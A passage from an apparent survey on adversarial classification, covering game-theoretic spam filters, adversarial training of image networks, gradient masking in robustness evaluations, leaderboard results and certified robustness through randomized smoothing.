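When spammers added words to messages in Ling-Spam, the filter owner's utility eventually alternated between two values. Suppose "meeting" is a good sign of legitimate mail in one round. Spammers add it to their messages, so in the next round it is common in spam and no longer helps them get through. They switch to other words, "meeting" again appears mostly in legitimate mail, and its weight recovers, so the spammers go back to it. The aware filter beat an ordinary one in every round, but neither player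 reached a strategy worth keeping. The example of the word filter and the image filter has the same cycle.

### Choosing at the same time

One way out of the cycle is to look for a Nash equilibrium after all. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, made this practical by replacing yes-or-no edits with smooth ones. The owner chooses word weights $w$, and the senders of mail, treated as a single player, move each training message from $x_i$ to $x'_i$ at a cost that grows with the square of the distance. In one version of the game, the owner minimizes

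$$\frac1n\sum_i\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x'_i}\big)+\frac{\rho_C}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

while the senders minimize

$$\frac1n\sum_i\log\!\big(1+e^{\,w\cdot x'_i}\big)+\frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_i\lVert x'_i-x_i\rVert^2 .$$

The label $y_i$ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The first term in each line is a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the number of errors. The owner's loss grows when a message is on the wrong side of the threshold. The senders' loss grows whenever a message scores high, whatever its true label, because all senders want their mail delivered. The senders therefore oppose the owner on spam but agree on legitimate mail. $\rho_A$ sets how heavily the senders are penalized for changing a message, and $\rho_C$ sets how heavily the owner is penalized for large weights.

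An equilibrium is useful only if both sides can expect the other to play it. If there are two, and each side picks a different one, both can do arbitrarily badly. Brückner and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that guarantee exactly one. At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), the penalties for large weights and large moves are strongly convex, and the players choose from bounded, convex sets. To rule out a second one, they also require the two losses to curve equally at every score, as these do, and the two penalties to be strong enough together. In the version above, it is enough that

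$$\rho_C\,\rho_A\ \ge\ 1.$$

The more easily senders can change their mail, the smaller the owner has to keep the classifier's weights. A remaining technical condition holds here because the difficulty of changing one message doesn't depend on the others.

The theorem corrects an earlier one in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009), which claimed uniqueness under other conditions. Kanzow found a gap in the earlier proof, which assumed that if two matrices each have eigenvalues with positive real parts, their sum does too. This is not always true. For example, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ and its transpose have only the eigenvalue 1, but their sum has the eigenvalue −2. In experiments on the corrected condition, the algorithm found the same equilibrium from every starting point, even when the penalties were up to four times weaker than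 the condition requires. With still weaker penalties, some runs ended at different equilibria or never converged.

Planning for an attack makes a classifier less accurate if the attack doesn't come. Brückner and colleagues measured this by comparing logistic regression with its equilibrium version on mail from an email service provider and from public mailing lists. They scored each filter by its F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags, and is 1 for a perfect filter.

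| | Logistic regression | Equilibrium version |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider, unaltered mail** | 0.957 | 0.924 |
| **Provider, equilibrium attack** | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| **Mailing lists, unaltered mail** | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| **Mailing lists, equilibrium attack** | 0.958 | 0.976 |

On the provider's mail, the equilibrium filter does 0.033 worse without an attack and 0.013 better with one, so it is the better choice only if an attack is more than about 70% likely. On the mailing lists, it is the better choice once an attack is more than about 15% likely.

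Real spammers may not play an equilibrium, so the test on later mail is more informative. For each of four collections of mail, Brückner and colleagues trained each filter on 400 old messages and tested it on 20 successive batches of newer ones, 80 batches in all. Equilibrium logistic regression was significantly better than the ordinary version on 59 batches and significantly worse on 5. It gained little on the one collection that covered only a few months, which makes sense if spammers had no time to adapt. But mail also changes for reasons unrelated to filters, so these results don't prove that the model predicted what spammers would do.

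The improvement was largest for small training sets, but computing the equilibrium could take up to 150 times as long as training the ordinary filter. The owner also needs a value for $\rho_A$, which was hard to tune because changing it made almost no difference on the newest mail available for tuning but a large difference on later mail. Brückner and colleagues set it by hand.

### Committing to a filter first

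Simultaneous choice assumes that spammers don't know which filter they face. In practice they can send test messages and see what gets through. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, therefore modeled the owner as the leader in a Stackelberg game. The senders see the filter $w$ and choose from $S(w)$, the set of changes that are best for them, and the owner solves

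$$\min_w\ \max_{x'\in S(w)}\ \text{owner's loss}(w,x').$$

This is a bilevel program, an optimization problem that contains another one. Such problems are NP-hard even when all their objectives and constraints are linear. Brückner and Scheffer avoid this difficulty by restricting the senders' problem so that it has a single solution, which they can write into the owner's problem as an equation. If the penalty for changing a message is the squared distance it moves, each message moves along the direction of the weights.

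The simplest case shows what the owner learns from this. If the senders' loss is just the average score, every message moves by $-w/\rho_A$ and its score falls by

$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\rho_A}.$$

With two weights of 3 and 4 and $\rho_A = 10$, the score falls by 2.5. If the owner halves both weights, the original scores are halved, but the fall shrinks to a quarter of its size, 0.625. Large weights therefore help the attacker more than they help the filter. The owner's best response also leaves a wider safety margin on the spam side of the threshold, because the owner expects spam to move across it.

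Brückner and Scheffer tested three versions, which differ in what the senders want, on the same four collections, again with 20 batches each. In the logistic version, the senders want low scores but gain less and less from lowering a score that is already low. The linear version is the simple case above. In the worst-case version, the senders want to maximize the owner's loss. The table compares the logistic version with the other two and with other kinds of filters.

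| Opponent | Batches won | Batches lost |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Worst-case version | 48 | 9 |
| Linear version | 23 | 10 |
| Simultaneous-play equilibrium | 16 | 14 |

The near tie in the last row suggests that, for this mail, who moved first mattered little. The senders' goal mattered much more. The worst-case version never lost significantly to plain logistic regression (29 wins, no losses), so anticipating an opponent with the wrong goal was still better than anticipating no opponent. But it did clearly worse than a version with the same loss for the owner and a more realistic goal for the senders.

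How well a worst-case model performs also depends on which changes it allows the attacker to make. Brückner and Scheffer compared the ordinary support vector machine with a worst-case version built for an attacker who rescales features. The worst-case version won 64 batches and lost 2. In the 2012 tests, Brückner and colleagues used a version built for an attacker who deletes up to 25 words from each spam message, and it won 20 batches and lost 30.

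### When the attacker is indifferent

The inner "max" in the owner's problem matters only if the attacker has more than one best response. Suppose two disguises are equally good for a spammer, but under filter A one gives the owner a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 5. Filter B gives the owner a loss of 3 whatever the spammer does. An optimistic owner assumes that the spammer will break the tie in the owner's favor and chooses A, while a pessimistic owner assumes the opposite and chooses B. Pessimism is the natural assumption about someone who means harm, but it has no effect in Brückner and Scheffer's method because they have already made the best response unique.

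Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, drop that requirement. Their attacker generates new spam and controls how often each of 1,000 words occurs in it. They replace the attacker's problem with a system of 5,000 equations in 3,001 unknowns that any solution must satisfy, and search numerically for values that come close to satisfying them all. They acknowledge that a solution of these equations may not be a true best response.

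Their proof that the attacker can have several best responses supports the pessimistic assumption less than it seems to. The best responses in the proof are different settings of the attacker's controls that produce exactly the same message, so the owner's loss is the same whichever one the attacker picks. The model may well have ties in which the attacker's choice hurts the owner, but the proof doesn't include an example.

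Benfield and colleagues trained filters on the 2,000 oldest of 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007, and on the 2,000 oldest of about 3.2 million Amazon reviews, some of them fake, of phones and accessories. They then tested the filters year by year. They used an existing measure called P4 instead of the F-measure because the F-measure can be high even for a useless filter. If 90% of mail is spam, a filter that blocks everything has an F-measure of 0.95 but a P4 of 0.

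On email, the new model was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001 and better in later years, as expected of a filter trained on invented future spam. It also beat Brückner and Scheffer's model every year from 2003. On reviews, it lost to that model from 2004 to 2006, then matched or beat it every year from 2007. But most of these wins are for the best of seven settings for the amount of invented data, and an owner would have to pick a setting without seeing future data. All seven settings won only on the reviews from 2012 to 2014. The best amounts were small, at 5% or 7.5% of the spam or fake reviews in the training data, and 25% was the worst setting for email in nearly every year. The results also depended heavily on where the numerical search started, and were best when the attacker began with something close to real messages.

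That suggests the attacker had too much freedom. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, add a limit on how much the attacker's message can differ from a real one. They use BERT, a language model, to represent each email as a list of 128 numbers, and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. In a small demonstration, they reworded a fake security warning so that it got past a filter but kept its meaning. The new version had a similarity of 0.992 to the original. A string of random letters had a similarity of only 0.735, yet it fooled the filter more thoroughly, with a loss to the attacker of 0.443, compared with 0.869 for the rewording. An attacker who cares only about evasion would send the random letters, even though they can't sell or steal anything. Requiring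 a similarity of at least 0.9 rules them out.

Brückner and Scheffer's method could not have used this measure, because the cosine isn't convex. Benfield and colleagues report that the restricted model did better on average than the existing approach. But the owner still has to choose the similarity limit, and the pairs of original and disguised messages that would help with that choice are rarely available.

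### When a better disguise makes a worse attack

Under a similarity limit, every permitted disguise counts as equally valuable to the attacker. Dritsoula and colleagues directly model the value an attacker loses by disguising an attack. In their game, which is equivalent to a zero-sum game, the attacker chooses how aggressive to be. A more aggressive attack earns the attacker more if the defender misses it, but it looks less like normal behavior.

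Suppose a spammer can send mild, medium or strong advertisements, worth 1, 2 and 3 to him, and loses 4 if the filter catches him. He sends one message in five. Of the legitimate messages, 60% look like mild advertisements, 30% like medium and 10% like strong, and the filter's owner loses 2 for each false alarm. If the owner always blocked strong advertisements and nothing else, the spammer would send only medium ones. If the owner blocked those too, the spammer would send mild ones, and the owner would be blocking legitimate mail without stopping any spam.

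In equilibrium, the owner never blocks mild messages, blocks medium ones 25% of the time and blocks strong ones 50% of the time. The higher chance of being blocked exactly cancels the extra value of a stronger attack. The spammer expects 1 from a mild advertisement, 2 − 1 = 1 from a medium one and 3 − 2 = 1 from a strong one, so he has no reason to prefer any of them.

At equilibrium, the spammer sends mild, medium and strong advertisements 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. Medium ones are three times as common as strong ones, as in legitimate mail. This ratio is necessary because the owner will block medium and strong messages at random only if the benefit of catching spam equals the harm from false alarms. For medium messages, both come to 0.48 per message received (0.2 × 4 × 0.6 for spam caught and 0.8 × 2 × 0.3 for false alarms), and for strong ones both come to 0.16. The model doesn't assume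 that the attacker imitates legitimate mail, but at equilibrium he does so within the range where the filter is uncertain.

The owner can produce the right chances by picking at random among three simple rules. One blocks medium and strong messages and is used 25% of the time, another blocks only strong messages and is also used 25% of the time, and the third blocks nothing and is used the remaining 50%. Dritsoula and colleagues show that a defender in their game needs only rules of this kind, which block every attack whose value to the attacker exceeds some threshold. They use this result to compute the equilibria efficiently, without searching through every possible classifier.

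### When nobody knows the payoffs

All of these models assume that the owner knows the attacker's goals and costs. Many also assume that the attacker knows the owner's, that each knows that the other knows, and so on, which game theorists call common knowledge. Spammers don't disclose their costs, and Dalvi and colleagues conceded that full knowledge was unlikely, but they thought each player could make a rough guess. Brückner and colleagues had trouble estimating $\rho_A$, which shows how rough that guess may have to be. If the owner builds the guess into the model as fact, the filter will rely far too heavily on its prediction of what the attacker will do.

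Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed in 2009, represents the unknown payoffs with probabilities. The classifier's owner assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want and believe, simulates the attacker's decision many times with values drawn from those distributions, and records how often the attacker chooses each attack. The owner then uses these frequencies to pick the action with the highest expected utility. The owner doesn't need to find an equilibrium, because the method treats the attacker's behavior as one of the uncertainties in the owner's own decision.

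Roi Naveiro and colleagues applied this to classification in 2019. In the calculation of Dalvi and colleagues, a given original either becomes $x'$ or it doesn't. Here it becomes $x'$ with some probability:

$$P_A(x'\mid +)=\sum_{x}P(x\mid +)\,\Pr[\text{attacker turns } x \text{ into } x'].$$

In the earlier example, the message needs two added words at a cost of 1 each. Suppose the owner thinks delivery could be worth anything from 0 to 5 to the spammer, with all values equally likely. The spammer then adds two words with probability 60%, and adds one word, where one is enough, with probability 80%. Weighting the four possible originals in this way gives about 1,520 instead of 2,500. The odds that the disguised message is spam are still more than 7,000 to 1, so the filter blocks it.

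The change matters more for the undisguised original. Ignoring any possible attack, the odds that it is spam are about 60 to 1. The filter of Dalvi and colleagues lets it through because, under its assumptions, a spammer would certainly have disguised it. If uncertainty about the spammer's payoff leaves a 40% chance that he didn't disguise it, the odds are about 24 to 1. That is well above the threshold of 5.5, so the filter blocks this message too.

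The owner still has to guess the probabilities, but a bad guess often leaves the label unchanged. If the owner wrongly thought that delivery was never worth more than 2, the odds for the disguised message would still be about 250 to 1. The attacker's beliefs are harder to deal with, because he may be simulating the owner in turn. The owner then has to guess what the attacker thinks the owner thinks, and at some point has to stop and assume an answer. A simulation also can't include a move that the owner hasn't thought of. An owner in 2004 who put probabilities on every possible change of wording would still have given zero probability to spam sent as a picture.

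## How are neural networks trained against a worst-case attacker, and how well do they hold?

The spam filters that anticipate an attacker all need a guess about what spammers want. The usual method for neural networks avoids the guess by assuming full opposition. The attacker may make any change $\eta$ within the budget $\varepsilon$, and he makes one that causes an error whenever such a change exists. The owner looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

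$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(x+\eta)\neq y\big]\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is 1 if some permitted change makes the network mislabel the input and 0 if none does. Its average over inputs is the adversarial risk. If a network mislabels 5% of unaltered photographs, and an attacker can make it mislabel another 20%, its adversarial risk is 25%.

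The maximum is inside the average because the attacker picks a separate change for each input, knowing the parameters and the true label. This makes the problem a Stackelberg game in which the owner moves first. The game is also zero-sum, since the attacker maximizes the same errors that the owner minimizes.

### The worst change to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two labels, the attacker's problem has an exact solution. The classifier computes the score $w\cdot x+b$ and predicts its sign. With the true label $y$ equal to +1 or −1, the margin $y\,(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the prediction is right. If each feature can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst change moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the margin. A feature with weight $w_i$ then takes $\varepsilon|w_i|$ off the margin, so what remains is

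$$y\,(w\cdot x+b)\;-\;\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

The input is safe if this is still positive.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that many small weights can add up to a large sum. Suppose one classifier relies on a single feature that always equals the true label, with a weight of 1. Its margin is 1, and an attacker with a budget of 0.02 can lower it to 0.98. Another classifier adds up 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01. Each feature averages 0.01 for positive inputs and −0.01 for negative ones, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2, so each is almost useless alone. Together they give an average margin of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of 0.2 in the margin, so this classifier errs less than once in a million unaltered inputs.

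The same budget of 0.02 lowers its margin by 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2. The average margin is now −1, so the classifier is wrong almost every time, even though no feature has moved by more than a tenth of its usual noise. If the attacker chose the direction of each move at random, the moves would mostly cancel too, and the score would typically change by only 0.02.

The loss of margin also depends on how the budget measures distance. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i\eta_i^2}$, the margin falls by $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. That square root is 1 for both classifiers, so both lose 0.02. The many-feature classifier is fragile only against an attacker who can change every feature by the full $\varepsilon$.

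An owner who knows the worst-case margin can use it in the training loss instead of the ordinary margin. The owner of a linear classifier can therefore train it against a fully opposed attacker without simulating any attacks.

### Ascent on the image, descent on the parameters

A neural network passes its input through many layers, and the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others. A small change to the image that lowers the margin may raise it when made slightly larger. No simple formula gives the worst change, so the owner has to search for it.

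The search can't use the error count, which is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary, so it gives no direction to move in. It uses a surrogate loss instead, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. Each step treats the network as if it were linear near the current image $x'$:

$$x' \;\leftarrow\; \Pi\big(x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'}\,\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\big).$$

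Here $\ell$ is the surrogate loss and $\alpha$ is a small step size. As in the linear case, the update uses the sign because each pixel should move as far as allowed in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value.

Goodfellow and colleagues computed each attack in one large step. In a paper published in 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues used several smaller steps and presented training as the minimax problem above, with the surrogate loss in place of the error. Their method is what people usually mean by adversarial training. It alters a batch of images by several steps of ascent on the loss with the parameters held fixed, then takes one step of descent on the parameters using the altered images. For the next batch, it computes a new attack against the updated parameters.

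According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, Madry and colleagues also set the standard test. It uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, and gives the attacker a budget of 8/255, which means each color value can move by up to 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, lists the Madry network at 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy, compared with 94.78% and 0% for an ordinary network. Both robust figures come from AutoAttack, a later suite of four attacks that has become the usual test.

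If the search is too weak, training can produce a network that resists only that search. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained one network against the single-step attack. By the end of training, it labeled 94.22% of images correctly under that attack, but only 75.43% of unaltered images and 1.49% under a ten-step attack. Networks normally do better on unaltered images than on attacked ones. A likely explanation for the reversal is that the attacker computes each change from the true label, and the network had learned to infer the label from the change.

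### An attacker who maximizes the wrong thing

Robey and colleagues also object to the surrogate loss itself. It suits the owner because cross-entropy, divided by log 2 (about 0.69), is never smaller than the error it replaces, so bringing the loss close to zero also brings the error close to zero. But an attacker can raise the loss without raising the error, because the loss is only an upper bound.

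Robey and colleagues illustrate this with an example for any number of classes. For instance, suppose there are 100 classes and the attacker can make either of two changes to an image. After change A, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.011, one wrong class 0.009, and each of the others 0.010. The true class is still ahead by 0.001, so the label is right, but the loss is −log 0.011 ≈ 4.51. After change B, the network gives the true class 0.499 and one wrong class 0.501. The label is now wrong, but the loss is only −log 0.499 ≈ 0.69. An attacker who maximizes the loss therefore picks A, even though only B causes an error.

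The example works because there are so many classes. If the classifier picks a wrong label, the true class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least 0.69. With 100 classes, the classifier can still pick the right label when its probability is barely above 1/100, where the loss is almost log 100 ≈ 4.61. At any loss between those two values, the label may be right or wrong. This range shrinks to between 0.69 and 2.30 with ten classes and disappears with two. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy against a spam filter with two labels therefore also maximizes the error, so the objection applies only with three or more classes.

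Robey and colleagues show that it already applies to a linear classifier with three classes. Their classifier gives an input $(x_1,x_2)$ the scores $(-x_2,\,-x_1,\,x_1)$ and predicts the class with the highest score. The input $(0,-1)$ has scores $(1,0,0)$, and its true class is the first. The attacker can move this input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

| Attacker's choice | New input | New scores | Loss | Label |
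|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest loss** | (0, −0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | right |
| **Highest lead for a wrong class** | (0.57, −0.43) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | wrong |

The change that maximizes the loss uses the whole budget to lower the true class's score and leaves two other classes tied just below it. To cause an error, the attacker has to use part of the budget to raise one of those two scores above the true class's.

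Robey and colleagues' remedy is to give the two players different functions to optimize:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta^*),y\big),\qquad \eta^*\in\arg\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{j\neq y}\ \big[f_\theta(x+\eta)_j-f_\theta(x+\eta)_y\big].$$

The owner still minimizes cross-entropy. For each wrong class $j$, the attacker looks for the change to the image that raises $j$'s score furthest above the true class's score, then keeps the change that gives the largest lead. If the largest possible lead is positive, the network mislabels the altered image, and if it is negative, no change within the budget can cause an error. The attacker therefore maximizes the error itself, but through a function that has useful gradients.

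The paper's title calls this a non-zero-sum game, which is true of the two functions used to compute the players' moves but can mislead about the players' goals. Robey and colleagues start from the zero-sum contest over errors and change only those functions. Their attacker has the same goal as before, with no manipulation cost and no interests of his own, unlike a spammer who loses sales when he sends pictures.

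The guarantee also depends on the attacker finding the largest possible lead, which gradient steps on a neural network may miss. On the owner's side, a low surrogate loss ensures a low error, but the parameters with the lowest loss need not have the lowest error. Robey and colleagues report that two groups of theorists claimed that, for linear classifiers under attack, no convex surrogate reliably leads to the lowest error, and that a third group challenged the claim.

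### What the corrected attacker improves

Robey and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a fairly small network and five attacks. An attack can miss adversarial examples, but any it finds are real, so the lowest accuracy across the five is the best estimate of worst-case accuracy. The table gives that figure for the best network saved during training and for the final one. TRADES and MART are well-known variants of adversarial training. TRADES penalizes the network for giving different outputs before and after the attack, and MART puts extra weight on images the network gets wrong.

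| Training method | Clean accuracy, best network | Robust accuracy, best network | Robust accuracy, final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 81.96% | 40.30% | 0.00% |
| Ten-step attack, as in Madry and colleagues | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| New attacker, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| New attacker, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

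The drop between the last two columns is called robust overfitting. In the paper's plots, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after training switches to smaller descent steps, then declines. Ten-step training loses about four points this way, while the new method loses almost nothing.

An owner can already avoid most of the loss by checking the network on held-out images and keeping the best version. The new method has a small advantage over networks chosen that way. Its ten-step version falls between the standard method and MART, and its twenty-step version beats MART by half a point. Both versions have better clean accuracy than MART.

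Robey and colleagues take the result as evidence that the wrong surrogate causes robust overfitting. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the new attacker also makes nine attempts on every image, one for each wrong class, while the ordinary attacker makes one. To tell whether the surrogate or the extra attempts explain the result, they would have had to give nine attempts to an attacker that maximizes cross-entropy as well. The extra attempts also make training considerably slower.

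When used only for testing, the new attack came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack on nine of the leading networks and ran about five times as fast. But one of AutoAttack's components, which also targets one wrong class at a time, came just as close. So practitioners had already dealt with much of the problem that Robey and colleagues explain, as far as testing is concerned.

### Why defenses look stronger than they are

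A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly under every permitted change. Testers can measure only the share it labels correctly under the changes they try, which is always at least as high. The gap depends on how well their attack suits the defense.

The classifier's owner commits to a defense first, so a realistic test would let the attacker study the finished defense and then design an attack for it. An attack that existed before the defense may be poorly suited to it.

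Such a test can be far off. In an extreme case, an undefended network's output is replaced with 1 for the top class and 0 for all the others. This doesn't change the predicted class of any image, so every adversarial example still works. But the output is now constant almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it never leaves the original image. The measured robust accuracy would equal the clean accuracy. An attacker who knew about the replacement would take gradients from the original scores and defeat the network as easily as before.

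Real defenses have had milder versions of this fault, called gradient masking. *Auto-ART* reports that even TRADES has it under some settings. When Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they re-tested more than 50 defended networks and found that the original evaluations had often overstated robust accuracy by more than 10 points. Four defenses on RobustBench, all from 2019 or 2020, have clean accuracies of 89% to 94% but robust accuracies of 0% to 1.35%.

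AutoAttack is a fixed attack, so a defense can be stronger against it than against attacks in general. MeanSparse, from 2024, is an operation inserted into a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. It appeared to improve some of the best networks on the leaderboard. Testers then attacked it with gradients computed through a smooth approximation of the operation. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes, with a separate RobustBench list.

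| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, an apparent gain of one to two points became a loss. Another defense, which adds a block based on differential equations to an existing network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% when testers also tried changes computed against the original network. The score of a further defense fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers ran some of the standard attacks more times.

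RobustBench's organizers invite attacks adapted to particular networks, and they rank networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. They also exclude some defenses, such as classifiers that use randomness or solve an optimization problem for each input, because these often make gradients harder to follow without making the classifier much more robust. The restrictions make a fixed test more trustworthy, but each score still reflects only the strongest attack found so far.

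### The best scores so far

These are the leading results on the standard tests. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test | Budget per color value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 network comes from a 2024 study of how robustness improves with scale and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. An attacker with the standard budget can still change the label on about one in five of the images the network classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is nearly 30 points above that of the 2018 network, and the leading networks still rely on adversarial training.

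The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones and also finds that the defended networks have somewhat lower clean accuracy. The robust figure deserves caution because it belongs to a network with MeanSparse and comes from AutoAttack alone. For CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy Bunzel reports is 75.28%, which is MeanSparse's score before the adapted attack.

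Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so the top scores have stood still partly because nobody has added newer networks. The leaderboard also leaves out some strong results. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) reported 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, also with a limit on the change to each color value, which is almost nine points above the leaderboard's best. The network had a billion parameters and was trained on a billion images.

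Each score applies only to the attack budget used in the test. On CIFAR-10, the best AutoAttack score in Bunzel's comparison is 87.28% with a smaller budget, a total Euclidean distance of 0.5. An owner also cannot use a score at 8/255 to predict what happens at 16/255 or when someone rotates the picture.

### Proving that no attack exists

Attacks can only show that a classifier fails, so the owner needs a certificate to show that it holds. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the label. The margin formula gives one for linear classifiers, since an input is safe if its margin exceeds $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$.

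Some methods prove similar bounds for small neural networks. One five-layer network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24% at 8/255, and known attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%. A stronger attack could therefore lower it by at most another 0.4 percentage points. But the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

Such exact methods don't scale well to large networks. The most widely used alternative is randomized smoothing, which Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, set out and extend. The owner makes many copies of an image, adds independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every color value of each copy, and runs the network $f$ on all of them. The smoothed classifier returns the label that wins the vote. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the winning label has probability $p>1/2$ under the noise, no change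 with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The proof doesn't depend on how the network works. Moving the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. The winning label loses the most votes if the network's boundary is flat and lies at right angles to the move, and even then its probability only falls to

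$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big).$$

This stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$. For example, if $\sigma=0.5$ and the winning label has probability 0.9, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and the certified radius is 0.64. A change of length 0.5 could lower the label's probability to 0.61 at worst, so the label would still win.

The radius can be larger if the remaining votes are split among several labels. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure, gives a version of the formula that also uses the runner-up's probability $q$:

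$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\big).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, a winner at 0.6 and a runner-up at 0.1, this gives 0.38, while the simpler formula gives only 0.13.

The owner has to estimate $p$ from a sample. Sun and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies and accept a 1-in-1,000 chance that the certificate for an image is wrong. If the classifier gives 9,000 copies the same label, the owner can claim only that $p$ is at least about 0.89, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.61. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the owner can claim only that $p\ge0.9993$, so no certified radius can exceed about $3.2\sigma$.

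More noise raises that ceiling but also makes the images harder to recognize. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. The last row shows Sun and colleagues' own method, in which a second smoothed network chooses the noise level for each image.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
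|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma=0.5$ | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| $\sigma=1.0$ | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

With $\sigma=0.5$, the certified radius cannot exceed 1.6, so certified accuracy at radius 2.0 is 0%. Choosing the noise for each image gives usable results at every radius, and Sun and colleagues show that it mostly beats earlier methods of the same kind. But at every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels has higher certified accuracy, so an owner who cares about only one radius does better with fixed noise.

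These figures are close to the leaderboard's, but the attack budgets are very different. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and changing all of them by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. A certificate of this kind would need at least that radius to cover every attack in the standard test. At 1.75, Sun and colleagues' method certifies 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images, whereas the best adversarially trained network keeps 73.71% accuracy against the attacks tried so far. An ImageNet photograph of the usual size has about 150,000 color values, so the corresponding radius for 4/255 is about 6, three times the largest in the table.

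Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be compared directly on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, where smoothing with $\sigma=0.25$ has a certified accuracy of 57.02% and the best accuracy under AutoAttack is 87.28%. The 30-point gap shows how much accuracy an owner currently has to give up to get a proof. It doesn't measure how many attacks remain undiscovered, because the two figures come from different classifiers.

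Certificates also take time to compute. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one high-end graphics card for ordinary smoothing and nearly 23 seconds for their own method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification almost ten times as fast as the standard method.

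## What is the lowest error any classifier can reach, and does randomizing help?

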